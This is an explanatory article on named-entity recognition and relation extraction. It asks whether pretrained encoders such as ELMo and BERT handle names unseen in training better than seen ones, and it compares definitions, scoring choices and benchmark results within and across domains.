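# Do pretrained language models recognise unseen names and relations better than seen ones, within and across domains?

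## What counts as an unseen name, and what exactly is being asked?

Named-entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and giving each one a type, such as person, organisation or location. Relation extraction (RE) is the task of finding the relations that the text states between the named things, for instance that a person works for a certain company. Both belong to information extraction, which turns prose into records that a program can store and search. A system for either task normally learns from sentences annotated by hand, but it then has to process far more text than anyone annotated. Much of what a reader wants from that text concerns people, firms and places that the annotated sentences never mention. Since about 2018, most such systems have relied on language models pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. Much research examines how well these models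 handle unfamiliar names, including when the subject or the kind of text changes.

### The two tasks in one sentence

Taillé's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Contextualization and Generalization in Entity and Relation Extraction*, illustrates both tasks with the sentence "Steve Jobs founded Apple in San Francisco." An annotator marks "Steve Jobs" as a person, "Apple" as an organisation and "San Francisco" as a location. Each of these occurrences is called a mention. The annotator also records relations, usually as triples of a head, a predicate and a tail, such as (Apple, founder, Steve Jobs). A physical-location relation also links Apple to San Francisco. In the simpler version of relation extraction, the system receives the correct mentions and only has to classify the relation between them. In end-to-end relation extraction, it receives only the sentence, so mistakes in finding the names carry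 over into the relations.

Most NER systems treat the task as sequence labelling, with one tag for every word. The common IOB scheme has a tag for the beginning of a name (B), one for any later word in it (I) and one for words outside any name (O). The example sentence, with its full stop, becomes B-PER I-PER O B-ORG O B-LOC I-LOC O. Because each word gets only one tag, the scheme can't mark a name inside another name, such as the place "China" in the organisation "Bank of China". Some later systems therefore drop the tags and classify every stretch of words up to a maximum length.

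A predicted mention usually counts as correct only if both its boundaries and its type agree with the annotation. From the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) come three measures:

- precision, P = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the predictions that are right;
- recall, R = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the annotated mentions that the system found;
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), the harmonic mean of the two.

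Suppose a system returns "Steve Jobs" as a person, "Apple" as an organisation and only "San" as a location. The truncated name counts as both a false positive and a missed mention, so precision, recall and F1 are all two thirds. Two standards are in use for relations, and Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2021) report both in *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction*. The "boundaries" standard requires the correct relation type and the correct boundaries for both arguments. The "strict" standard also requires the correct entity type for each argument.

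### Pretrained encoders, domains and genres

Before a neural network can tag a word, it has to represent the word as a list of numbers. Older word vectors such as GloVe give every word one fixed list, so "Washington" has the same list whether it refers to the president or the city. A pretrained encoder computes the list from the surrounding sentence. ELMo, from 2018, combines two networks, one trained to predict each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it. BERT, published a year later, learned mainly by filling in hidden words using the context on both sides. This training needs no human labels, so it can use far more text. According to Taillé, ELMo was trained on 0.8 billion words, compared with 0.2 million in the annotated training set of the most popular English NER benchmark.

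To apply ELMo to the task, researchers usually freeze its pretrained weights and train a smaller network on top of them. They usually fine-tune BERT instead, which means they continue training the whole model on the labelled sentences, together with a small output layer that produces the tags.

Papers in this literature often use "domain" and "genre" as synonyms. Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017) distinguish them in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*. Domain is the subject matter of a text, and genre is its general character, which shows in register, sentence length and vocabulary. Financial text is a domain, whereas broadcast news is a genre. Tweets mix many domains and genres, but the three researchers class them as a genre for simplicity. In most papers, an out-of-domain test means training a system on one dataset and testing it on another that differs in subject, genre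 or period, and often in all three.

### Definitions of "unseen"

A name is seen or unseen relative to one set of labelled training sentences. Pretraining text does not count, so an unseen name can still occur thousands of times in the text BERT was pretrained on. The definitions differ in other respects.

Augenstein and colleagues use the simplest test, counting a name as unseen if its written form occurs in the test data but not in the training data. They ignore the name's type, so a name counts as seen even if it had a different label in training. In a small corpus of Usenet discussions, the systems scored close to zero even on seen names because, according to an error analysis, those names had usually carried a different label in training.

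*Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (2020), whose definitions reappear in Taillé's thesis, also takes type into account and divides unseen names into partial matches and new names. A test mention is an exact match if the training set contains the identical string, including capitalisation, under the same type. Otherwise, it is a partial match if it shares at least one word, excluding stop words such as "of" or "the", with a training mention of the same type. All other mentions are new.

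Tu and Lignos (2021) classify mentions differently in *TMR* (Tough Mentions Recall). They call a mention Unseen-Tokens if its exact sequence of words never occurs as a labelled mention in training, and Unseen-Type if the sequence does occur as a mention but never with the type it has in the test sentence. Their example of Unseen-Type is Newcastle, which the training data label as a city and the test data as a football club. The name Unseen-Tokens can mislead, because the individual words may appear in the training data. "John Brown" is still Unseen-Tokens if the training data label only "John Henry Brown", or if they contain "John Brown" but the annotators left it unlabelled.

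A small example shows how much the definition of "unseen" matters. Suppose the training data contains only one labelled mention, "Bank of England", labelled as an organisation.

| Test mention | Augenstein and colleagues | *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* | Tu and Lignos |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank of Japan", organisation | unseen | partial match | Unseen-Tokens |
| "Nomura", organisation | unseen | new | Unseen-Tokens |
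| "England", location | unseen | new | Unseen-Tokens |
| "Bank of England", location | seen | new | Unseen-Type |

"Bank of Japan" shares the word "Bank" with a known organisation, and only the three-way split counts this as a partial match. "England" is unseen under all three definitions. The word occurs inside a training mention, but that mention is an organisation, so it cannot make a location a partial match. Under the other two definitions, "England" is unseen because no training mention consists of that word alone. The last row, where a writer uses the bank's name for the building, is the only one where all three columns differ substantially. The mention is seen under one definition, new under another, and familiar with an unfamiliar type under the third.

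In *HardEval*, Bernier-Colborne and Langlais (2020) look at single words, and distinguish those that never occur in the training text from those whose label in the test sentence is not their most frequent label in training. "Japan" and "Nomura" are in the first group. The location "England" is in the second, because the training data would lead a system to expect part of an organisation there. The three-way split counts both "Nomura" and "England" as new, although training gives the system no information about "Nomura" and misleading information about "England".

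Taillé and colleagues apply the same three-way split to relation triples. If the training data contain (Apple, founder, Steve Jobs), the same triple in a test sentence is an exact match. (Apple, founder, Steve Wozniak) is a partial match, because Apple already appears in the same position in a training triple of the same relation type. A founder triple is new if neither the company nor the person appears in its position in any founder triple in the training data. A relation can therefore be new even when both of its names appear often in training.

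### Scoring the two groups separately

Once the test mentions are grouped, recall is easy to compute for each group, because every annotated mention belongs to one group and the system either found it or missed it. Precision, and therefore F1, is harder to compute for each group because its denominator includes false positives, which correspond to no annotated mention. If a system marks "Spring" as a person in a sentence about the weather, the annotation gives no basis for counting that error as seen or unseen.

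The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Take an invented test set with 100 seen and 100 unseen mentions, and a system that finds 90 of the first and 70 of the second and also makes 30 false predictions. Recall is 90% and 70% whatever one does with the errors. F1 is another matter:

| Where the 30 false positives go | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Seen minus unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the unseen group | 94.7 | 70.0 | 24.7 |
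| Left out | 94.7 | 82.4 | 12.4 |
| All to the seen group | 81.8 | 82.4 | −0.5 |

The system and its output are identical in all three rows, yet the gap ranges from almost 25 points to slightly below zero. The last row is an extreme case, but its direction is realistic, since a tagger that has learned "Spring" as a surname will make its mistakes on familiar strings like that one. A natural rule is to look up the predicted string in the training mentions and count the error in the group where that string would belong. This rule still requires further decisions, because when a system shortens "Bank of Japan" to "Japan", the annotated mention may be unseen while the wrong prediction is a familiar string.

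Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. Tu and Lignos report only recall for their groups, because it is unclear which false positives should count towards a subset's precision. Augenstein and colleagues report precision and F1 for seen and unseen names, but they compute them only on positive test samples, so, as they note, the figures do not add up to their overall scores. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* gives F1 for exact, partial and new mentions without stating a rule for false positives. Gaps reported in different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same dataset. Comparisons between systems within one paper are much safer, because the same rule applies to all of them.

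### How many test names are already familiar

Most of the evidence on NER comes from three English datasets. CoNLL03 consists of newswire, with many sports reports, and has four entity types: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous. OntoNotes is larger and covers newswire, magazines, broadcast news, broadcast conversation, telephone calls and web text. Its 18 types include dates and quantities. WNUT17 contains tweets, YouTube comments and other text by internet users, and its makers chose the test set so that none of its names occurs as a mention in the training set. The counts and overlap figures below come from Taillé.

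| Dataset | Training mentions | Test mentions | Exact match | Partial match | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | 23,499 | 5,648 | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| OntoNotes | 81,828 | 11,257 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| WNUT17 | 1,975 | 1,079 | none | 12% | 88% |

More than half of the names in the CoNLL03 test set, and two thirds of those in OntoNotes, thus already appear in the training data with the right type, although in other sentences. Taillé calls such proportions unrealistic. Annotation is worthwhile only if the system goes on to process orders of magnitude more text than was annotated, and the share of familiar names will then be lower. A high overall score on these two benchmarks can come largely from memorisation, which means giving a name the label it had in training whatever the sentence says.

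The average also hides large differences between types. In CoNLL03, exact matches make up 82% of location mentions in the test set, 54% of organisation mentions and only 14% of person mentions. Newspapers keep writing about the same countries and large cities, while the people in the news change. Another 43% of person mentions are partial matches, often a known first name or surname in a new combination. Any comparison of seen with unseen names in this dataset therefore partly compares places with people, and some of the gap between seen and unseen names may come from that difference instead of from novelty.

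Independent counts agree well after allowing for their different definitions. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais find that 46.0% of the CoNLL03 test mentions are unseen and so 54% are seen. Using a corrected version of the dataset, Tu and Lignos put 46.1% in Unseen-Tokens and 1.5% in Unseen-Type. Subtracting both leaves 52.4%, very close to the 52% that Taillé reports with the type requirement. The choice of whether to count type therefore affects fewer than 2% of mentions here, although it looked important in the Bank of England example.

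The unit of counting matters more. If each distinct name counts once, the same count by Bernier-Colborne and Langlais gives 64.7% unseen for CoNLL03, and the figure for OntoNotes rises from 32.0% to 55.1%. This is because names that recur in the test set tend to be the ones that also occur in training. The differences are starker in biomedical text. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) computes the Jaccard overlap of training and test data, which is the number of items in both divided by the number in either. In JNLPBA, the overlap is 35.9% for words but 6.6% for whole names. In CellLink, it is 9.1% for whole names but 40.6% for the database concepts they refer to, so many of the new names are new ways of writing concepts that also occur in training.

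Overlap falls when training and test data come from different datasets. Taillé maps the types of OntoNotes and WNUT17 onto the four types of CoNLL03 and drops those without a counterpart. In the remapped OntoNotes test set, 42% of mentions exactly match a mention in the CoNLL03 training set, compared with 69% for OntoNotes's own training set. The share matching CoNLL03 is still 70% for locations, but only 18% for organisations and 16% for persons. The WNUT17 test set excludes only names found in its own training data, so 7% of its mentions still match CoNLL03.

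The share of unseen names varies widely between corpora, even when the training and evaluation data come from the same dataset. Augenstein and colleagues count 35.1% unseen names in the development part of CoNLL03 and 93.1% in a Twitter corpus with 321 training mentions. Part of the difference comes from size, since a small training set contains fewer names, and part from the variety of the genre.

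### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Do pretrained models do better on unseen names?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

1. Is a model's score higher on unseen names than on seen ones?
2. Does pretraining raise the score on unseen names by more than it raises the score on seen ones?
3. Does the gap between seen and unseen names change when the test data come from another domain or genre?

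Pretrained language models almost never recognise unseen names better than seen ones. In every configuration of *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, F1 is highest on exact matches and lowest on new names, a gap of more than ten points. *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark of classical Sanskrit, still finds far lower recall on unseen names for every model it tests, including Google's Gemini.

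The second question concerns a gain, and a model can gain most where it remains weakest. Say that a tagger without pretraining scores 95 on seen names and 80 on unseen ones, and that a comparable tagger with a pretrained encoder scores 96 and 86 (the numbers are invented). The gain is one point on seen names and six on unseen ones. The unseen names still trail by ten. Writing F for the score, with "pre" for the pretrained model and "base" for the other, the two ways of putting the result are the same equation:

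(F<sub>pre,unseen</sub> − F<sub>base,unseen</sub>) − (F<sub>pre,seen</sub> − F<sub>base,seen</sub>) = (F<sub>base,seen</sub> − F<sub>base,unseen</sub>) − (F<sub>pre,seen</sub> − F<sub>pre,unseen</sub>)

The left side is the extra gain on unseen names, and the right side is the amount by which the gap shrinks. "Pretraining helps most on unseen names" and "pretraining narrows the gap" are therefore the same finding when gains are measured in points, and neither implies that unseen names are now easier to recognise than seen ones. Gains in points can also be larger for the group with more room to improve. A tagger that scores 95 on seen names can gain at most five points there, so a larger gain on unseen names may reflect this ceiling as well as any special benefit of pretraining.

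Answering the third question requires separate scores for seen and unseen names, both within and across domains, because the overall score depends on both the gap between the two groups and the share of test mentions that were seen. If s is that share, overall recall is s × R<sub>seen</sub> + (1 − s) × R<sub>unseen</sub>. Suppose a tagger has a recall of 95% on seen names and 80% on unseen ones in every domain. Its overall recall would be 87.8% on the CoNLL03 test set, where s is 52%, but 81.1% on the remapped WNUT17, where s is 7%. A lower overall score in a new domain therefore does not by itself show that the gap between seen and unseen names has widened.

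## How did taggers without contextual pretraining handle unseen names?

The most extensive evidence on taggers without contextual pretraining comes from Augenstein and colleagues, who compared three widely used systems in 2017, a year before ELMo. When the training and test data came from the same corpus, all three scored far lower on unseen names than on seen ones. When the systems were trained on newswire and tested on other corpora, the gap was much smaller, and in a few corpora it reversed.

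The study covers seven collections of English text, which provide 19 test sets. MUC 7 and CoNLL03 are newswire, ACE and OntoNotes contain six genres each, and MSM, Ritter and UMBC consist of tweets. The collections use different lists of entity types, so the researchers kept only persons, locations and organisations and treated everything else as ordinary text.

### What each system knew about a new name

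Two of the systems, CRFSuite and Stanford NER, are conditional random fields. They learn a weight for each feature of a word and for each pair of neighbouring tags, then pick the tag sequence with the highest total weight. CRFSuite's features are the word itself, the two words on either side, the word's capitalisation pattern, and its prefixes and suffixes. It uses no outside resources. Stanford NER has similar features but simplifies the capitalisation patterns of long words, so more words share one. Its developers had tuned these features on CoNLL03.

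An unseen name can still have familiar features. Augenstein and colleagues give the example of "Xoxarle". If the training data contain "Kenneth" and "Simone", the system has weights for a seven-letter capitalised word and for a final "e", but none for an initial "X". In their data, unseen names had more unfamiliar features than seen names, and Stanford NER scored lower on the unseen names. Within each group, however, a larger share of familiar features was not clearly associated with a higher score.

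SENNA, the third system, is a neural network with word vectors learned from unlabelled text. Collobert, Weston and colleagues trained these vectors on 852 million words of Wikipedia and Reuters news (*Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, 2011). The network gave a score f(x) to a real window of words x and a score f(x′) to the same window with its middle word replaced. The training loss was max(0, 1 − f(x) + f(x′)), which reaches zero once the real window scores at least one point higher. Words that fit the same contexts ended up with similar vectors. The nearest neighbours of "France" were Austria, Belgium and Germany, whereas in a network trained only on labelled data the nearest was "persuade". With the new vectors, F1 on CoNLL03 rose from 81.47 to 88.67.

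A name missing from the labelled data could thus resemble names in it. This only worked for words in SENNA's dictionary of 130,000 entries, because all other words shared a single vector for rare words. For these other words, SENNA had to rely on capitals, the neighbouring words in a five-word window and, in the version Augenstein and colleagues tested, a gazetteer (a list of known names). SENNA is therefore a pretrained system of a sort but, like GloVe, it gives each word one fixed vector.

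### Results within the same corpus

The table gives macro averages, which weight every test set equally, so the 314 names in ACE's Usenet test set count as much as the 18,379 in OntoNotes newswire.

| System | Seen, same corpus | Unseen, same corpus | Gap | Seen, trained on OntoNotes newswire | Unseen, trained on OntoNotes newswire | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRFSuite | 75.02 | 45.61 | 29.41 | 51.46 | 45.22 | 6.24 |
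| Stanford NER | 83.79 | 48.48 | 35.31 | 54.41 | 50.60 | 3.81 |
| SENNA | 79.85 | 58.08 | 21.77 | 62.42 | 47.37 | 15.05 |
| Mean | 79.55 | 50.72 | 28.83 | 56.10 | 47.73 | 8.37 |

The study's text gives some different figures, with a gap of 35.68 for Stanford NER and overall averages of 76.74 for seen names and 53.76 for unseen ones. The difference in the overall averages seems to come from a misprint in the detailed results. For seven test sets, SENNA's row for unseen names exactly repeats Stanford NER's row for seen names. The numbers printed as SENNA's seen scores for those test sets look like its unseen scores, and reading them that way gives an unseen average of 57.92, close to the printed 58.08. The averages in the text include the faulty rows, so the gap of 28.83 is more reliable than the 22.98 between those averages.

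Most of the loss was in recall. Average recall across the three systems fell from 73.32 on seen names to 43.10 on unseen ones, while average precision fell from 91.25 to 73.53. The taggers more often missed a new name than mislabelled it. The precision figures are too high because they leave out cases where a tagger marked ordinary text as a name.

SENNA beat Stanford NER by almost ten points on unseen names and trailed it by about four on seen ones. The three researchers suggest that SENNA's few, dense features help with new names but slightly reduce accuracy on familiar ones. This is early evidence that unlabelled text helps most with unseen names, but the two systems also differ in architecture and in their use of a gazetteer, which may explain part of the gap. SENNA also had an advantage on CoNLL03 because part of its unlabelled text came from the same Reuters corpus as the CoNLL03 articles.

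Results on ACE's broadcast news, where all names are in lower case, show how much CRFSuite and Stanford NER depended on capitals. Trained and tested on that genre, both scored just under 17 on unseen names, while SENNA scored 51.32.

The amount of labelled data also mattered. Augenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with every training set cut to 321 names, the size of the smallest, UMBC. Stanford NER's score fell from 87.10 to 54.58 on the CoNLL03 newswire test set and from 70.34 to 51.31 on the MSM tweets, which reduced the gap between them from almost 17 points to about three. SENNA's average lead over Stanford NER grew from 1.3 points to 4.9, so the pretrained vectors helped more when labelled data was scarce.

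Scores on seen names also vary between corpora, so novelty does not explain all the differences. The three systems averaged 76.42 on seen names in ACE's broadcast conversations and 70.86 in its weblogs.

All three systems were already old in 2017. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* calls the experiments comprehensive but notes that the models date from 2005 to 2011. A newer network with GloVe vectors still had a 14-point gap on CoNLL03, scoring 95.1 on exact matches and 81.1 on new names. This gap is not directly comparable with those of the older systems because it was measured with partial matches in a separate category.

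### Results when training on newswire

To test out of domain, the researchers ran the models trained on OntoNotes newswire on the other 18 test sets without adaptation. The average score on seen names dropped to 56.10, about 23 points below the in-corpus result, while the score on unseen names dropped by only three points, to 47.73. The gap between seen and unseen names shrank because seen names became harder to recognise, whereas *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* later found a wider gap out of domain.

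The ranking of the systems also changed. SENNA had the smallest gap when trained and tested on the same corpus but the largest out of domain, where Stanford NER overtook it on unseen names.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of domain, because the size of the training set changed too. OntoNotes newswire has more than 33,000 training names, more than any of the training sets it replaced, some of which had only a few hundred. On the Usenet discussions, Stanford NER's overall F1 rose from 3.58 to 16.82 with the larger, unrelated training set.

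The corpora also differ in age. The CoNLL03 articles date from 1996, and Augenstein and colleagues date OntoNotes newswire to between 2007 and 2014. They use "entity drift" to mean changes in the names that represent a type, such as "Yeltsin" giving way to "Putin" among persons. They infer that drift is faster on Twitter, because no Twitter corpus covers more than 16.2% of the mentions in another, while OntoNotes newswire covers 35.4% of those in CoNLL03. Corpus size could instead explain the difference, since the small MUC 7 training set covers only 6.8% of CoNLL03, although both are newswire from about the same time.

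The annotation guidelines differ too. OntoNotes has separate types for products, events and works of art, and another that combines nationalities with religious and political groups. CoNLL03 divides names into types differently, so a tagger that follows the OntoNotes guidelines correctly can lose points on CoNLL03. Lower-case text caused the most extreme failure. CRFSuite and Stanford NER scored zero on ACE's lower-case broadcast news because they had learned to rely on capitals in their training data. SENNA, which converts every word to lower case and stores the capitals as a separate feature, scored only 10.44.

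The Usenet results show that leaving out false alarms can make the scores for seen and unseen names much higher than the overall score. Out of domain, Stanford NER scored 58.99 on the seen names in Usenet and 33.90 on the unseen ones, but its overall F1 was 16.82. Its overall precision was 10.48, so about nine in ten of its predictions were wrong, and the separate scores for seen and unseen names leave out most of those errors.

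### Where unseen names scored higher

Augenstein and colleagues list four test sets on which the average out-of-domain score was higher for unseen names than for seen ones. Their detailed results contain a fifth, UMBC.

| Test set | Seen | Unseen | Unseen minus seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 Test A (development set) | 56.85 | 67.26 | 10.41 |
| CoNLL03 Test B (test set) | 54.85 | 59.52 | 4.67 |
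| MSM tweets | 33.56 | 52.18 | 18.62 |
| Ritter tweets | 41.92 | 42.55 | 0.63 |
| UMBC tweets | 36.98 | 37.81 | 0.83 |

The last two differences are too small to mean much, especially since UMBC has only 189 test names. For SENNA alone, scores were still higher on seen names in both corpora.

The three researchers suspect that testing out of domain encourages better generalisation. They also point to the regular contexts in CoNLL03, which has many cricket reports full of players' names. The first explanation mostly restates the result. The second is plausible for CoNLL03, since a list of players is easy to recognise even if every name in it is new, but it does not apply to tweets. The researchers set MSM aside as a small and noisy outlier and call the other differences relatively small. But a difference of more than ten points on Test A is not small, and 11 of the other 17 test sets have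 fewer names than MSM.

Conflicting labels are another possible cause, since the study counts a name as seen regardless of its type. A tagger that has learned a name as a location will get it wrong where the test data label it as an organisation, but it has no learned label for a new name. Precision fits this explanation, as it was lower for seen names than for unseen ones on both Test A (74.53 against 79.63) and MSM (57.41 against 67.64). Nobody has checked the individual errors, so this remains a hypothesis. These results also come from taggers without contextual pretraining, so they cannot show that pretrained encoders recognise unseen names better.

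### The memorisation baseline

Augenstein and colleagues also built a tagger that only memorises. It stores every name in the training data and gives each matching string its most frequent label, preferring the longest match, such as "New York City" over "New York". It does not use the rest of the sentence. Its average F1 within the same corpus was 26.24, compared with 54.84 to 60.55 for the three real systems.

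Such baselines are sensitive to their exact rules. The baseline in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) tagged only strings that had a single type in the training data. It reached an F1 of 59.61 on the English test set, with a recall of 50.90. The 2017 baseline reached an F1 of only 32.33 on the same test set, with a recall of 23.01, although about half of the names in the test set also appeared in the training data. The earlier baseline also covered miscellaneous names, but the published descriptions do not fully explain the gap.

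According to Augenstein and colleagues, the baseline consistently predicts how well real systems do, both within and across domains, so memorisation-like behaviour accounts for a large part of the systems' performance. They report no correlation coefficient for this, but their scores for the 19 test sets give a moderate correlation of about 0.58 between the baseline and Stanford NER. That is about as strong as the correlation they report for tag density, the share of words that belong to a name (0.57, or 0.62 after adjusting for corpus size). The share of unseen names predicts Stanford NER's score better, with a correlation of about −0.75.

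They also describe a consistent trend in which the real systems do better when trained on OntoNotes newswire than on a corpus's own training data wherever the memorisation baseline does. But the baseline improved with newswire training on nine test sets, and Stanford NER improved on only six of them. On the other three, all three real systems got worse. In OntoNotes broadcast news, the baseline rose from 23.55 to 30.57 while Stanford NER fell from 85.80 to 47.94.

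Even a perfect correlation would not prove that the systems memorise. A larger training set gives the baseline more names, but it also gives a real tagger more sentences from which to learn how names are used, and repetitive text helps both in a similar way. A tagger that learned only from context could therefore do well on the same corpora where a lookup table does well. The scores on unseen names show that the systems did more than memorise. The baseline cannot label an unseen name correctly, yet Stanford NER scored 82.72 on the unseen names in the CoNLL03 test set after training on the same corpus. Measuring how much of the score on seen names comes from memorisation would require changing the name but keeping the sentence, or the reverse, and the 2017 study did neither.

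## Does pretraining help more on unseen names than on seen ones?

In most early tests, a pretrained encoder raised F1 by more points on unseen names than on seen ones, especially when the tagger moved to a new domain. The advantage is less consistent when gains are measured as a share of the remaining errors, and it can disappear or reverse on tweets and other user-written text.

*Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (2020) provides the most direct evidence. It trains the same small tagger on different inputs and changes one component at a time, whereas SENNA and Stanford NER differed in several ways at once.

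### The inputs and the two controls

The tagger is a BiLSTM-CRF. The BiLSTM is a pair of recurrent networks that read the sentence in opposite directions, which makes each word's representation depend on its neighbours. The CRF layer then chooses the tag sequence, as in CRFSuite and Stanford NER. Both parts learn only from labelled sentences. The researchers fed this tagger four kinds of word representation:

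- GloVe supplies 300 numbers per word, learned from web text. A second version adds 50 numbers from a small network that reads the word's letters and learns only from the NER training set.
- ELMo first turns the letters of a word into a vector without looking at any other word. Its two language models then add context from the left and the right, and the tagger learns how to weight the layers.
- Flair also uses two language models that run in opposite directions, but they work character by character. A word's vector joins their states at its first and last characters.
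- BERT represents pieces of words. The researchers took the last four layers of its large version.

They kept ELMo, Flair and BERT frozen.

One control, ELMo[0], keeps only ELMo's first layer, which has the same pretraining and 1,024 dimensions as the full model but represents each word without its context. The difference between ELMo and ELMo[0] measures how much the tagger gains from context learned in pretraining. The other control replaces the BiLSTM with a linear map that scores each word's tags from that word's vector alone. Comparing the BiLSTM with the linear map shows how much the tagger gains from context learned from NER labels, except for the little that the CRF still learns about neighbouring tags.

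Taillé gives an example where each kind of context helps. ELMo[0], which lacks ELMo's context, represents "McDonald" much like a person's name, so the tagger mislabels the restaurant in "a disturbance at a McDonald's fast-food restaurant". Adding ELMo's context corrects this, but the BiLSTM alone does not, because the name is missing from its training data. In the headline "VANCOUVER AT SAN ANTONIO", where the cities stand for sports teams, the BiLSTM corrects the labels and ELMo's context alone does not. The BiLSTM has learned this convention from the labelled sports reports, whereas ELMo's pretraining text contains few headlines in capitals, and city names in it usually refer to places.

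### Gains in points

The table gives F1 for the BiLSTM tagger trained on CoNLL03. Asterisks mark versions of OntoNotes and WNUT17 with entity types remapped to those of CoNLL03. Scores are averages of five runs, and gains are differences between these averages.

| Test set | Mentions | ELMo[0] | ELMo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | exact | 95.8 | 95.9 | 0.1 |
| | partial | 87.2 | 89.2 | 2.0 |
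| | new | 83.5 | 85.8 | 2.3 |
| OntoNotes* | exact | 93.6 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| | partial | 76.8 | 79.2 | 2.4 |
| | new | 66.1 | 72.4 | 6.3 |
| WNUT* | exact | 52.3 | 55.8 | 3.5 |
| | partial | 50.8 | 52.7 | 1.9 |
| | new | 32.6 | 36.5 | 3.9 |

On CoNLL03, pretrained context hardly changes the score on exact matches but adds 2.3 points on new names. On OntoNotes*, the gain on new names is nine times the gain on exact matches. On WNUT*, the two gains differ by only 0.4 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

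Exact matches still score highest throughout. ELMo's context narrows the gap between exact matches and new names from 27.5 to 21.9 points on OntoNotes*, but only from 19.7 to 19.3 on WNUT*.

The pattern on OntoNotes* also holds without a change of domain. When the tagger was trained on OntoNotes* itself, ELMo's context added 0.2 points on exact matches and 4.4 on new names.

### Is it only a ceiling effect?

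A tagger that already scores 95.8 on exact matches has little room to improve. One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the distance between the old score and 100:

share of errors removed = (F<sub>ELMo</sub> − F<sub>ELMo[0]</sub>) / (100 − F<sub>ELMo[0]</sub>)

F1 is not an accuracy, so this is only a rough measure of errors, but it compares strong and weak groups more fairly. For new names in CoNLL03, the result is 2.3 / 16.5, or about 14%. The table gives this measure for both networks, along with the linear map's gains in points.

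| Test set | Mentions | BiLSTM: errors removed | Linear map: gain | Linear map: errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | exact | 2% | 1.5 | 19% |
| | partial | 16% | 6.7 | 34% |
| | new | 14% | 11.5 | 37% |
| OntoNotes* | exact | 11% | 2.0 | 24% |
| | partial | 10% | 9.5 | 31% |
| | new | 19% | 12.7 | 29% |
| WNUT* | exact | 7% | 9.2 | 19% |
| | partial | 4% | 10.4 | 18% |
| | new | 6% | 5.1 | 8% |

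On CoNLL03 and OntoNotes*, ELMo's context removes a larger share of errors with both networks for new names than for exact matches. The ceiling therefore does not fully explain the extra gain on new names in these datasets, although the difference on OntoNotes* is small with the linear map (29% against 24%).

WNUT* is a clear exception to the claim that pretrained context helps most on unseen names. Exact matches score only about 52 without ELMo's context, so they have ample room to improve, and the context removes a slightly larger share of their errors than of errors on new names. With the linear map, exact matches also gain more points than new names, 9.2 against 5.1. However, exact matches make up only 7% of WNUT*, fewer than 80 mentions, so a handful of names could produce much of the difference. The small variation between runs does not remove this doubt, because every run uses the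 same test names.

Wrong labels in the test data complicate the calculation too, because even a perfect tagger would score below 100. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*, corrected 65 sentences in the CoNLL03 test set and 14 in the training set. After retraining, their ELMo tagger's F1 rose from 91.79 to 92.65. Some apparent errors on familiar names may therefore be annotators' mistakes, which no encoder could remove.

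### How much of the gain comes from context?

ELMo[0] is also pretrained, so comparing it with ELMo leaves out part of pretraining's effect. GloVe with letters is a better baseline for measuring the whole effect of replacing fixed word vectors with a newer encoder. The table shows each input's gain over that baseline with the BiLSTM trained on CoNLL03. The first number in each cell is for exact matches and the second is for new names.

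| Input | CoNLL03 | OntoNotes* | WNUT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo[0] | 0.5 / 0.4 | −0.3 / 5.7 | −3.6 / 13.0 |
| ELMo | 0.6 / 2.7 | 0.4 / 12.0 | −0.1 / 16.9 |
| Flair | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 1.7 | 0.3 / 9.5 |
| BERT | 0.4 / −0.9 | 1.2 / 13.1 | 1.5 / 12.8 |

Measured this way, the gains out of domain are almost entirely on new names, including on WNUT*. But on WNUT*, 13.0 of the 16.9 points gained with ELMo come from its context-free layer. The researchers attribute this to word form. About 20% of the words in WNUT* test mentions are missing from GloVe's vocabulary, compared with 5% in CoNLL03 and 3% in OntoNotes*. ELMo can build a vector for any spelling and was trained to do so on a huge corpus, whereas the character network used with GloVe was trained only on the NER training set. On WNUT*, a tagger trained on CoNLL03 with ELMo scores 41.0, compared with 38.0 for one trained on WNUT*'s own data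 with GloVe and the character network.

The results are much less impressive within CoNLL03, where frozen BERT scores 82.2 on unseen names, slightly below the 83.1 of GloVe with character-level input. A newer encoder therefore doesn't necessarily do better on unseen names when the training and test text are similar.

### The headline figures and the genres

The study's abstract reports that pretrained context raises overall F1 by at most 1.2% in relative terms on CoNLL03, against 13% on WNUT*. The 1.2% matches the rise from 90.7 with ELMo[0] to 91.8 with ELMo, both using the BiLSTM. The 13% matches the rise from 37.6 to 42.4 between the best WNUT* results for each input, but these come from different networks, the BiLSTM for ELMo[0] and the linear map for ELMo. When both inputs use the same network, the rise on WNUT* is 9% with the BiLSTM (37.6 to 41.0) and 18% with the linear map (35.8 to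 42.4).

Relative gains also look larger when the starting score is low. The two headline figures correspond to gains of 1.1 and 4.8 points. Both use the overall score, so neither compares seen with unseen names.

OntoNotes* permits a finer comparison because it covers six genres. These are overall F1 scores for the BiLSTM trained on CoNLL03:

| Genre | GloVe + letters | ELMo[0] | ELMo | Flair | BERT | ELMo minus ELMo[0] |
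|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news | 86.3 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 0.6 |
| Broadcast conversation | 80.4 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 78.0 | 87.2 | 2.4 |
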